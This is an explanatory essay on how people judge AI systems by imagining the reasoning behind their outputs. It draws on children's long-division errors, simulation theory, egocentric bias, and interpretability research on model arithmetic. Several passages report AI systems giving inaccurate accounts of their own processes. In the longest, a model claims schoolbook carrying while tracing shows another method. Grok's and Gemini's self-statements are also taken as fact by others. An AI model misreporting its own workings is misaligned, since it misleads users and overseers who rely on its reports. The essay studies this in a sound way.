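# Judging AI systems by imagining the reasoning behind their outputs

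## What a rater infers from an AI system's output

People judge AI systems mostly by their outputs. A rater, meaning anyone who judges AI outputs for training, testing or their own use, reads an answer, a story or a piece of code and decides whether it is good. Usually the rater is also judging whether the system works, which depends on outputs nobody has seen yet. For example, a company may want to know whether a model can handle next month's customer letters, when the rater has seen only twenty replies to last month's.

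To generalize from a few outputs to many, raters tend to judge a system the way people judge each other. They work out how they would have arrived at the output themselves, assume the system reasoned the same way, and expect it to do so in the next case. The reasoning they attribute to the system is the rater's imagined reasoning. The system's process is the computation that actually turned the input into the output, and it may be nothing like the imagined reasoning.

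### A correct long division

A teacher asks a pupil to work out 468 ÷ 6. The pupil divides 46 by 6, writes 7, subtracts 42, brings down the 8 and finishes with 78. The teacher marks it correct, concludes that the pupil can do long division, and expects the pupil to get the next problem right.

*Analysis of elementary school students' errors in multilevel division operations* (Nurwahid, Hidayatulloh and Rosmaiyadi, 2026) documents two cases in which this expectation fails. Twenty fifth-graders took a written test, and two whose mistakes were typical were interviewed. Both solved 468 ÷ 6 with correct working throughout. For 624 ÷ 6 both wrote 14 instead of 104, and for 21042 ÷ 7 both wrote 306 instead of 3006. One explained that he had done 624 ÷ 6 the same way as the problem before, and he probably had. When the number in hand was too small to divide, he moved on to the next digit without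 writing a zero in the answer. That situation doesn't come up in the middle of 468 ÷ 6, so the faulty procedure and the correct one produce the same working.

Leaving out the placeholder zero in long division is a common mistake. In *A Study of Mathematical Misconception about the Algorithm of Long Division* (2016), 19 fourth-graders at a Thai school, a quarter of the group, made it. A teacher who knows this will set 624 ÷ 6 next, because a pupil who leaves out the zero will get 14 instead of 104.

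Now suppose the teacher types 468 ÷ 6 into a chatbot and gets 78, with the same neat lines of working. It is very tempting to draw the same conclusion, even though this time she has only the page to judge from. With the pupil, she could also rely on having taught the method herself and on years of seeing how children get it wrong.

### Three questions in one mark

Her tick runs together three questions that have different answers and need different evidence:

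- Is this output good? She can multiply 78 by 6 and see. It makes no difference who or what produced the number.
- What process produced it? The number alone can't settle this, and the working settles it only if the working is a true record.
- Will the system do well on other cases? This is what she actually wants to know, and it concerns problems she hasn't set.

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, offer one way to make the last question exact. Let $f$ be the system's behaviour, $g$ the skill in question (here, correct division) and $A$ a set of inputs. To say that the system has the skill over that set is to say

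$$f|_A \approx g$$

that is, the system's outputs match the correct ones across all of $A$. The tick confirms a match at one point of $A$. Anwar and colleagues also want evaluators to keep apart the claims that a capability is absent, partly present or robustly present, and one point is hardly enough to choose between the last two.

A rater who imagines the reasoning behind an output can use it to predict how the system will do on other problems. If a teacher knew that a pupil was using the correct algorithm for division, she could infer from one example that the pupil would get every division problem right, apart from occasional slips. If she knew nothing about the pupil's process, she would learn very little from one right answer and would need to set many problems of different kinds. Knowing the process can therefore replace a great deal of testing, but being wrong about it can lead to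 wrong predictions about all the problems that were never tested.

A wrong output can also come from a sound process. Cambridge Mathematics' *directing attention to long division* distinguishes systematic errors, where a pupil accurately follows a procedure that cannot work, from slips, where the pupil miscalculates or misplaces a digit while following a sound one. It reports a study by Camos and Baumer of 56 French pupils aged 10 and 11, in which 70% solved 59 ÷ 8, which takes 29 steps by repeated subtraction, and 21% solved 7993 ÷ 27, which takes 82 steps. Many of those who failed the long problem could apply the algorithm to shorter ones, so a wrong answer to 7993 ÷ 27 is rather weak evidence that a child lacks the method.

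### What a language model is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in and produces text. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) defines the term by the transformer architecture, the network design that nearly all such models share, and by training on a large body of text. Developers break the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the network's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The model generates an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the input before producing the next. It produces arithmetic and computer code the same way.

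A model that has only had this training continues text, and it doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further, in one of two broad ways or in both. Preference training uses human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer fits a scoring function $r$ to their choices, often with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

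$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

and then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The other way uses checkable rewards: a program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. A checkable reward for 468 ÷ 6 goes to 78 whatever computation led there. It deals with the question of whether the output is good and leaves the process alone.

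Many current models write step-by-step reasoning text, also called chain of thought, before they answer. This text breaks the problem into parts and builds up the solution, and it looks like a pupil's working, but the model generates it token by token like any other output. An evaluator has to establish separately how faithful it is, that is, how well it reflects the process that produced the answer.

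Early attempts to teach neural networks long division show that a model can write good working and still get the answer wrong. Cambridge Mathematics describes a model that Saxton and colleagues trained on 2 million examples in 2019. It answered every place-value question and nearly every addition and subtraction correctly, but got less than 40% of long divisions with remainder right. In 2021 Recchia trained a similar model on 200 examples with the steps written out, and it scored above 80%. In one of its failures, the working is correct until the last line, where the model gives a remainder of 0 for no visible reason. A teacher who had read everything but that line would have expected the answer to be right. These were small models, and the percentages are no guide to current systems.

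Some people simply ask the model about its process. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, recounts how major news outlets reported that xAI was fixing lapses in the safeguards of its chatbot Grok. The company had announced nothing of the kind. A user had asked Grok for a heartfelt apology, and Reuters, it appears, took the result for an official statement. In another of Ball's cases, lawyers suing Google for copyright infringement cited output from its model Gemini "confirming" that a certain novel was in its training data. From a human author such an admission would be real evidence, because people generally know which books they have read. A model has no access to its training data once training is over, so on the usual understanding of the technology the admission is just more plausible text. (The publishers' law firm replied that its case rests on long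 verbatim extracts in Gemini's output, which is a much better kind of evidence.)

### Competence and performance

The pupil who can divide but fails on 7993 ÷ 27 illustrates the distinction between competence and performance, which cognitive scientists take from Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on one occasion under particular conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and concludes that neither passing nor failing a single test establishes whether a system has a capacity.

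The conditions that affect a language model's performance include some that would hardly matter to a person, such as the format of the request or how the software splits it into tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model, straight out of its initial training on text, that cannot reply in the form a psychological test requires. The test measures whether someone can keep track of another person's false belief. The model may still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one, which suggests that it has some of the competence but lacks the means to show it. Human participants also often get instructions and practice trials, while the model gets only the question. The psychologist Chaz Firestone criticized human–machine comparisons for this in 2020, and *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) takes up the criticism in its advice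 to test designers.

A model's failure on a task can also be harder to interpret than a pupil's usually is. The model may lack the skill, it may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or its developers may have trained it to hold back. Anwar and colleagues point out that a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model gets right, looks the same in all three cases.

*XCOMPS* (2025), a test of conceptual knowledge in many languages, ranks methods by how directly they measure a model's competence. Asking the model questions measures performance rather than competence, because wording and surface cues affect the reply. Comparing the probabilities it gives to a correct and an incorrect sentence comes closer to measuring competence. Reading its internal activity comes closest, and *XCOMPS* treats that as a direct measure. This seems too strong, because finding that a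 network contains some piece of information doesn't show that the network uses it when it answers.

A rater can wrongly credit a system with an ability because its output looks like an able person's, or wrongly deny that it has one because it fails in a way no able person would. The second mistake resembles what the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, the denial of human-like capacities in animals. Both mistakes can come from projection, which is attributing human difficulties, preferences or methods to a system without evidence that it has them.

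### Where people rate AI outputs today

A rater's inference has its largest effect in preference training, because the developer uses her choices to train the model. Her click records which answer she preferred but not why. If she chose an answer because it read like the work of someone who knew the subject, the scoring function learns to reward text that reads that way. Anwar and colleagues warn that annotators' biases can produce wrong evaluations and, through training, encourage the behaviour those biases favour.

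The simplest kind of rating used in testing is a score on a fixed scale for the output at hand. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators scored every turn that a model produced. They used a five-point scale for how closely its meaning matched a reference reply, a three-level scale for style, and a yes or no for whether the reply was reasonable. They answered yes or no on reasonableness because people in a pilot study could not consistently rank one reasonable reply above another.

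In side-by-side comparisons, raters often move from judging the outputs to judging the systems. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) tested a voice model that talks while it works on a problem against a version that stays silent until it has the answer. Three annotators per case compared the two on 50 multi-step problems and said which system they preferred overall. They chose the talking one in 85.3% of cases and found it more responsive in 99.3%. These results are good evidence of how the model comes across to a listener, but not of which system will solve the next problem.

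In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), English and psychology students read 60 pairs of stories without knowing their origin and made six forced choices about each pair, on qualities such as authenticity and empathy. Judging a story's authenticity seems to require imagining someone who wrote it.

Three experts, two computer science PhDs and a postdoctoral researcher, graded 60 model answers for *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) to check an automated judge, a language model using the same rubric. The correlation between the human and automated scores was 0.34, and the average gap was 0.75 points on a ten-point scale. The paper calls this agreement practically meaningful. A small gap with a low correlation more likely means that the experts and the judge both gave most answers similar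 scores, but often disagreed about which answers were better.

Ordinary users judge an AI system by deciding whether to rely on it, rather than by filling in a form. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, model this decision with a "human generalization function", in which a person sees what an AI system gets right or wrong, forms a belief about where else it will succeed, and uses it there. They collected about 19,000 examples of these generalisations across 79 tasks and found them consistent enough to predict by automated means, whether or not they were right.

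The user comes away with a mental model, which in psychology means a partial and sometimes inaccurate picture of how a thing behaves. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), on AI writing assistants, follows earlier work on music recommenders in distinguishing functional mental models, which cover how someone can use a system, from structural ones, which cover how it works. Users who imagine a system's reasoning are building a structural model from their own imagination. In the music study, researchers instead explained to people how the recommender worked, and people's mental models became more accurate.

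### Why raters imagine the reasoning

Imagining the reasoning behind an output is attractive mainly because it takes little effort. It requires only one output and a minute or so, whereas testing directly whether a system does well across a set of cases means collecting the cases, finding the right answers and running the system on all of them. Jim Everett, a psychologist whom Ball interviewed, attributes much of people's misplaced trust in AI to limited time and competing demands, which lead them to go with an answer that seems intuitively plausible.

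Often there is also no answer key, as with a short story or career advice. A rater can still ask whether the output looks like the product of sound thinking, but may rely on other signs of quality instead. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), the depth of an answer and the number of its references raised evaluators' satisfaction even when the answer's credibility was doubtful.

The method has a decent record when used to judge people. Kaufmann explains in *Teachers' judgment accuracy* that researchers measure teachers' accuracy by correlating their judgements of pupils with the pupils' test scores. A meta-analysis of 33 studies, *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (2016), found an average correlation of 0.43, with 0.50 for intelligence and 0.34 for creativity. That is well above chance but far from perfect. It is only indirect support for the method, since teachers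 have much more to go on than a single answer and the correlations don't show how they reached their judgements.

Better evidence comes from work on pupils' arithmetic, in which researchers explicitly reconstructed the pupils' reasoning. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) show a pupil's sums, including 328 + 917 = 1345 (the right answer is 1245). The pupil carries 1 from the ones column, adds it to the tens, and then adds it again to the hundreds, like a child who counts carries on his fingers and forgets to fold them back. Brown and colleagues invite readers to check this diagnosis by using the faulty procedure to predict the pupil's wrong answers to two new sums. Brown and Van Lehn later described diagnostic programs that had analysed thousands of pupils' work in a similar way. They counted errors as systematic if some procedure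 exists that produces them.

This works because the pupil's procedure is usually the teacher's own with a small change in it. Even then, finding the change can take a while. Whenever a column came to ten or more, another of Brown and colleagues' pupils wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. For much of a school year, his teacher thought his mistakes were random. Given a word problem about a family's road trip, he correctly worked out that he had to add 2975 and 1828, but answered 3191. The teacher saw only the answer and decided that he had trouble with word problems too.

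## How people simulate another's reasoning, and when this works

A teacher who works out how a pupil got an addition wrong is using an everyday ability that philosophers and psychologists call mindreading, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Researchers have debated how people do this since the 1980s. On one account, people use their own minds as a model of the other person's, much as a rater does when imagining the reasoning behind an AI system's output. The debate is about how humans understand other humans, but it has produced a clear statement of when this method should work and many experiments in which it fails.

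### Using one's own mind as the model

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed this account, simulation theory, in articles published in 1986. Alvin Goldman took it up in 1989 and developed it most fully in his book *Simulating Minds* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) introduces it with the example of a chess player who wants to know her opponent's next move. She imagines sitting on the other side of the board, decides what she would do there, and expects her opponent to do the same.

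The encyclopedia explains the procedure with the example of Frank, who is standing outside a café. Frank wants a beer and believes that the café sells it. An observer who isn't thirsty can pretend to have the same desire and belief, and use her own decision-making to reach the decision to go in. She doesn't go in, because her decision-making is running "off-line", cut off from action. Instead, she attributes the decision to Frank. In Goldman's version, she does this by first noticing through introspection what kind of mental state the simulation has produced, and then judging that Frank is in that state.

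Gordon thinks introspection is unnecessary. The observer can imagine being Frank, rather than imagining herself in Frank's place, and learn what he believes by asking what is true from his point of view. To learn whether Frank believes the café is open, she asks, as Frank, whether it is open. A rater could likewise ask what she would do with a request, or what something like the AI system would do with it, but she can answer the second question only if she knows what the system is like.

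Simulation theorists hold that people by default attribute their own current mental states to the other person, without adjustment. People adjust when they notice a relevant difference between themselves and that person. Suppose an acquaintance is about to vote, and one candidate seems to you the obvious choice. You might then remember things he has said, or how he dresses, and try to imagine a different sort of person in the voting booth, who might well choose the other candidate.

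People can predict some of another person's answers without any pretence, by working out the answers themselves. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, imagine that Stich wants to know what answer Nichols will get for 123 + 456 + 789. Stich does the sum himself, gets 1368, and predicts that Nichols will get 1368 too. Stich and Nichols are critics of simulation theory, but they accept that people do this. The prediction would still succeed if Nichols added in a different way, since every correct method leads to 1368. A rater who correctly predicts a system's right answers has therefore learned very little about whether it works as she does. Wrong answers are more informative, because different methods tend to go wrong in different places.

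### From the output back to the reasoning

In all these examples, the simulator starts from beliefs and aims and arrives at a decision. A rater, however, already has the output and wants to know what led to it. She can't run her own thinking backwards, but she can guess at some reasoning, run it forwards and see whether it produces that output.

In 1962 Halle and Stevens proposed a model of speech perception in which a listener recognises speech sounds with the same system she uses to produce them. The system generates candidate sounds off-line until one matches what she hears. Nichols, Stich and colleagues, in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, describe this as perhaps the earliest detailed simulation account in cognitive science.

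A teacher can do the same with the pupil who wrote 14 for 624 ÷ 6. The pupil may have left out the placeholder zero in 104 or misread the problem as 84 ÷ 6, and the teacher can't tell which from one answer. If the pupil then writes 306 for 21042 ÷ 7, the teacher can be fairly sure the pupil is leaving out zeros, because the other explanation would need a second misreading that also happened to match a missing zero.

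Generating and testing can only find candidates that somebody thinks of. The teacher thinks of the missing zero because she has seen other children leave it out. If the true process never occurs to her, she will settle on another candidate that fits, and the fit will look as good as if she had found the true one.

### Theory-theory

The main rival to simulation theory is theory-theory, the view that people understand each other by applying generalisations about minds, most of which they couldn't put into words. One such generalisation is that people will normally decide to take an action if they want a result and believe the action will bring it about. Theory-theorists disagree about whether children work these generalisations out from evidence, as scientists do, or are born with some of them.

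Simulating another person's reasoning is usually compared to testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel. To predict how an aeroplane will behave in a storm, an engineer can calculate from aerodynamic theory or test a scale model. With the model, she doesn't need the equations, because the same physics acts on it. *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* argues that, similarly, a person simulating someone else doesn't need to represent the laws of psychology, because she embodies them to the extent that she is like the person she is simulating.

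Some cases suit theorising and others suit simulation. If you know that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, you can infer, without imagining anything, that he is happy. Heal concedes that nobody can simulate the effects of a drug they haven't taken, so predicting these takes knowledge about the drug. In support of simulation, Goldman (2005), in *Simulation Theory*, points to patients whose brain damage has reduced their own experience of fear, disgust or anger. They are also worse at recognising that emotion in other people's faces, although they still understand what it is. One would expect this if people recognise an emotion partly by having a trace of it themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus that people both simulate and theorise, with no agreement yet on how much each contributes.

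The part of the debate that matters most for unfamiliar minds began with an objection from Daniel Dennett. He argued that if he imagines being a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on how much he knows about the physics of bridges. He asked why imagining being another person should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that it is different because people resemble each other and do not resemble bridges. You can simulate something relevantly similar to yourself by just letting your own mind run, but if it is radically unlike you, you have to guide the simulation with a theory of how it works.

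Frank Jackson objected that simulation still depends on theory, because the simulator must assume that other people are psychologically like her. One answer is that the similarity only has to exist, and the simulator need not believe in it or even think about it. That seems right as a defence of simulation theory, but it also shows why relying on simulation is risky. If people can simulate others without checking for similarity, they will also do so when there is none, and the result will feel just as convincing.

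A rater who simulates an unfamiliar system needs no knowledge of it, but her prediction is only as good as her resemblance to it. A rater who theorises will go wrong at first if she applies generalisations she learned from people, but she can replace them as she finds out what the system does. She doesn't have to resemble the system to do this, just as engineers can predict the behaviour of bridges very well from theory.

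Some philosophers would say that a rater can't simulate a machine. *The practical other* describes simulation as imagining having the other's first-person view of the situation, so only sentient beings can be simulated. If current AI systems have no such view, the rater is imagining a person who might have written the output. She could still draw conclusions about the system, but their accuracy would still depend on whether the system works like the person she imagined.

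### What has to be alike

Goldman states the condition for accuracy in his reply to Dennett. A simulation should give the right result if its starting states and the process that works on them are both the same as the target's, or relevantly similar. Write $T$ for the target's process and $s$ for the states it starts from, and $R$ and $s'$ for the rater's. The rater predicts $R(s')$, the target produces $T(s)$, and the prediction is safe when

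$$s' \approx s \quad \text{and} \quad R \approx T$$

in the respects that bear on the output. The requirement that $R \approx T$ is process similarity: the rater's thinking and the system's process have to be alike in the respects that matter to the judgement.

How much similarity is enough depends on the judgement. A pupil who leaves zeros out of his answers is similar enough to his teacher on 468 ÷ 6, which is 78, but not on 624 ÷ 6, which is 104. A rater therefore needs to know whether a system thinks like a person on the problems she wants to generalise to, rather than whether it does so in general.

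The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a prediction can also be right because two different methods happen to agree, as when both get a sum right. Simulation theory is an account of how people arrive at their attributions, not of whether those attributions are justified. Its defenders say the method mostly succeeds among humans because people perceive and reason in very similar ways. For example, two people looking at the same scene will nearly always see the same thing. If they are right, the method's success among humans is no reason to use it on anything that lacks this similarity.

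### Egocentric errors

Even when one person simulates another, the starting states are often wrong. To simulate someone who knows less than you do, you have to keep your own knowledge out of the simulation, which takes effort and often fails. When it fails, people attribute to others what they themselves know, believe or feel. Psychologists call this egocentric bias, or the curse of knowledge when it concerns knowledge. *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self–other and memory–belief distinctions* mentions studies in which people assumed that others shared their thirst.

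Adults rarely fail the simple tests that young children fail, so Birch and Bloom devised a harder one, described in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four in different colours, and goes out. Her sister moves the violin and then rearranges the containers. Some participants read that she moved it to "another container", and others that she moved it to the red one. All then estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container when she returned. Vicki's belief is the same in both versions, so the ratings should be too, but what participants knew about the violin biased their estimates. The bias does not appear reliably on every such test, and *The unreliability of egocentric bias* reports problems with one of the newer ones, the Sandbox Task.

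Epley and colleagues explain egocentric bias as anchoring. People start from their own perspective, adjust step by step towards the other person's, and stop too soon. Simulation theorists treat the bias as evidence for their theory, since people who use themselves as a model of others would be expected to show it.

A rater can mistakenly assume that a system had the same information she did, whatever its process is like. If she knows the company's refund policy but the model received only the customer's letter, she may wrongly judge its reply careless. She can correct this fairly easily by looking up what the model received, but a difference between its process and her own reasoning is much harder to find.

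### Lottery tickets and coffee mugs

Nichols, Stich and Leslie looked for cases where egocentric bias could not explain people's wrong predictions. They argue that a simulation can go wrong only if the predictor's decision-making differs from the target's or the predictor starts from the wrong pretend beliefs and desires. If people consistently mispredict a decision when neither is likely, they probably aren't simulating.

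Stich and Nichols used a finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office and later offered to buy them back. People who had been assigned a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, and people who had chosen their own asked for $8.67. When Stich and Nichols read a description of the experiment to a group of students, the students predicted no significant difference. Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris objected that the students were poorly placed to imagine being Langer's subjects. The students heard about both conditions at once, whereas each subject knew only one. They also made their prediction a minute or two after hearing about the purchase, while Langer's subjects had owned their tickets for days.

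Stich and Nichols accepted the objection and ran a better experiment with their colleagues. First they showed that the delay didn't matter. Thirty people did a five-minute grammar task and got a ticket for a $30 lottery. The half who chose their ticket asked for $6.29 on average to sell it, and the rest asked for $1.60. Then 77 new participants watched a videotape of an actor doing the same thing. Those who saw him choose a ticket predicted a selling price of $7.82 on average, and those who saw him receive one predicted $9.37, so the difference was in the opposite direction from the real one. After the experimenters discarded guesses above $15, the averages were $4.62 with a choice and $3.47 without. The difference between the two groups' predictions wasn't statistically significant in either analysis.

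With fewer than forty people in each group, the experiment can't rule out that viewers expected a small effect, but they clearly didn't expect one as large as the real effect. The same viewers predicted the actor's answers in the grammar task and got 84% right, scored against the experimenters' own judgement of the sentences. So in a single session, people predicted one kind of judgement well and another badly, and apparently couldn't tell from the experience of predicting which was which.

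Loewenstein and Adler's experiment on coffee mugs, which Stich and Nichols also cite, is an even harder case for simulation theory, because the predictor and the target are the same person and their mental processes could hardly be more similar. The experiment tested whether people can predict the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for something you own than others would pay for it. Participants looked at a mug, imagined owning it and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Shortly afterwards the experimenters gave them the mug and asked again, and they wanted more than they had predicted.

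Goldman replies that the inputs were wrong after all. He cites work by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, among others, on how badly people imagine themselves in situations they are not in, including their own future. On this account, someone without a mug can't fully imagine having one. This is a reasonable answer for the mugs because independent evidence supports it. A similar explanation might apply to the lottery tickets, since watching a man choose a ticket may not feel much like choosing one, but that is conjecture. However, if simulation theorists can blame any failed prediction on wrong inputs, failed predictions no longer test the theory.

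Heal instead restricts simulation to thoughts that are rationally linked, and holds that pretend beliefs and desires don't set off the irrational processes that real ones do. Owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so on her view simulation wouldn't predict that owners ask a higher price. Stich and Nichols object that she stretches her notion of rationality to fit the results. They compare the mugs with a story in which two travellers each reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky, 96% of people said the second man would be more upset. That prediction is presumably correct, but it is hard to see why his reaction is more rational than wanting more money for a mug one owns.

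They suggest keeping Heal's idea but dropping the part about rationality. Imagined beliefs and desires can drive some of the mind's mechanisms but not others, and only experiments will show which. If so, a person can share a process with the target and still fail to simulate it, because imagining the situation doesn't start the process. Even between two humans, having similar processes would then be less of a guarantee of successful simulation than Goldman's condition suggests.

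### The argument from error

In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) argues that people's mistakes about other minds tend to go in one direction, which suggests they come from a false theory rather than from simulation. A waterslide example shows the difference. When asked where an inner tube will land after it leaves a spiral slide, many people draw a curved path, as if the tube would keep curving, and almost nobody draws a path that bends the other way. Someone who answered by sending a small ring down a scale model of the slide would also make mistakes, but they would scatter evenly around the true landing point.

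Her best example is an experiment by Ruffman with four-year-olds. A child and an adult sit in front of two dishes, one with red and green beads and one with only yellow beads. Someone moves a bead, hidden from view, from the red-and-green dish into a bag. The child knows that the bead is green, but the adult doesn't. The experimenter then asks the child what colour the adult thinks it is. A child who simulated the adult correctly would say that the adult doesn't know, and one who failed to set her own knowledge aside would say green. Most children say red, and none say yellow. They seem to apply the rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

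Adults also use general rules about people to predict what others will say. Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. The spouses claimed responsibility about equally for good and bad events, but expected their partner to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who had never met the couples expected an even stronger bias. This expectation looks like a generalisation about how self-serving people are. The spouses can't have got it by looking inward, because they were not self-serving themselves.

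Saxe accepts that wrong inputs to a simulation explain the curse of knowledge, which is also an error in one direction. An error in one direction is therefore not enough to show that someone is using a theory. The argument depends on cases like the red bead, where no plausible mistake in the inputs would produce the answer people give. Those cases are convincing evidence against the view that people only simulate, but people may still simulate some of the time. Saxe herself favours a combination in which a theory of mind sets up the simulation and corrects it.

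When the target is an AI system, consistent errors would be harder to interpret. A rater might be applying a false generalisation, or she might be simulating faithfully with a mind that works differently from the system. Either could produce the same error every time.

### How much one right answer shows

The experiments above are mostly about predicting what someone will do. When a rater infers a process from an output, her conclusion depends most on which alternatives she considers. A small calculation with invented figures shows how much.

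Suppose a rater gives a system one division problem. Before seeing the answer, she thinks it equally likely that the system has a general method for division ($M$) and that it doesn't. With the method it would get the problem right with probability 0.95, allowing for slips. Without it, she thinks, it would have to guess, and would be right with probability 0.05. The answer is right, and Bayes' rule gives

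$$P(M \mid \text{right}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.95$$

Now suppose the system could also have memorised this particular problem, so that its chance of a right answer without the method is really 0.80. The same answer then gives

$$P(M \mid \text{right}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

One right answer has raised her confidence from 50% to 54%, not to 95% as she first thought. Her arithmetic was correct both times, but she had used 0.05 as the chance that a system without the method would be right. That figure is correct for a system that guesses, the only alternative she had considered, but "without the method" covers every other way of reaching the answer. If a system without the method has a 79% chance of having memorised the problem, and otherwise guesses, its overall chance of being right is $0.79 + 0.21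 \times 0.05 \approx 0.80$.

Someone who generates candidate explanations from her own experience can easily make this mistake. People work out a long division or guess, and hardly anyone has memorised the answer to one, so the 0.05 would be about right for a pupil. A system trained on a large part of the world's text is more likely to have memorised the answer.

Asking more questions of the same kind raises the rater's confidence only slowly. If a system without the method had an independent 0.80 chance of solving each problem, the rater would need about seventeen right answers in a row to reach 95% confidence that the system has the method. The answers may also not be independent. If all the problems come from one textbook that the system has memorised, seventeen right answers are hardly better evidence than one.

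A right answer is much stronger evidence when the system can't have memorised the problem. If the chance of getting it right without the method is 0.05, one more right answer raises the rater's confidence that the system uses the method from 54% to 96%. But a right answer to a new problem only counts against explanations that predict a wrong one. The pupil who leaves out zeros hasn't memorised anything, and he will get any number of new problems right as long as none of the answers needs a zero.

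## How AI computation differs from human reasoning

Whether an AI system's process is similar enough to a rater's own thinking is a factual question. For a few simple tasks, researchers can now partly answer it by examining the computation inside a network. Addition is one of the best studied of these tasks, and it is a good test case because nearly every rater learned the same method at school and will automatically imagine the system using it.

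### How one language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how two-digit addition works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They broke the model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that often respond to something a person can describe, and then altered some features to see whether the output changed as they expected.

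A pupil adding 36 and 59 on paper starts with the ones, gets 15, writes 5 and carries 1. Then he adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. He can't finish the tens until he has done the ones. The model instead runs two computations in parallel:

- One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
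- The other finds the last digit. Features that respond to a 6 and a 9 at the ends of the two numbers feed into a "lookup table" feature, which works like one entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model answers 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. Many people have also memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, so that part of the method is familiar. The unfamiliar part is the estimate, which the model uses where the pupil would carry.

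This difference affects what a wrong answer means. As a simplification, suppose the model picks the number with the right last digit that is nearest to its estimate $r$. Its answer to $a + b$ is then correct whenever

$$|r - (a + b)| < 5$$

An estimate of 92 is 3 too low, which is close enough to produce the correct answer, 95. An estimate of 89 would be 6 too low and produce 85. A teacher who saw 85 would wrongly conclude that the pupil had forgotten to carry the 1. She could test this with a sum that needs no carrying, such as 31 + 52. A pupil who forgets to carry would still get the correct answer, 83, while an estimate 6 too low would produce 73.

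The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the computation behind the 95 in this longer exchange, they found the same features as before and no sign of the schoolbook method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites other work in which models' explanations failed to describe what determined their decisions, and investigates whether developers can train models to explain themselves more accurately. A rater who asked the model for its explanation would have heard the method she expected and become more confident of a false conclusion.

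A rater could also underestimate what the model is doing. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active in many texts that don't look like arithmetic, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes are counted from 1959, so volume 36 is from 1995, and the model predicts that year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who saw only the correct year would probably assume that the model had memorised it.

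These findings come from one model, old and small by the standards of late 2026, that answered without writing out its working. A model that writes down each column before it answers may well add differently. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture a small fraction of what the model does.

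### Other findings about addition

Researchers who studied other models have described the computation in several ways. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) calls it a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a sum between 240 and 270, and together favour the right answer. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Position along a helix can stand for a number's size, and position around it for a remainder such as the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm, which works like moving a hand around a dial. On a dial with ten hours, moving the hand forward 9 hours from 6 brings it to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language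 models learn similar periodic representations of numbers, so such representations are probably not limited to those three models.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) describe a process closer to the schoolbook method in *Modular Arithmetic*. They found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in the openly available models Llama 3 and OLMo 2. They gave a model 347 + 231 (= 578) and replaced the activity of its units group with the activity from 261 + 512 (= 773). The model then answered 573, with only the last digit changed. This is surprising because these models take in a number like 347 as a single token and produce the whole answer at once, so nothing in the input or output separates the digits.

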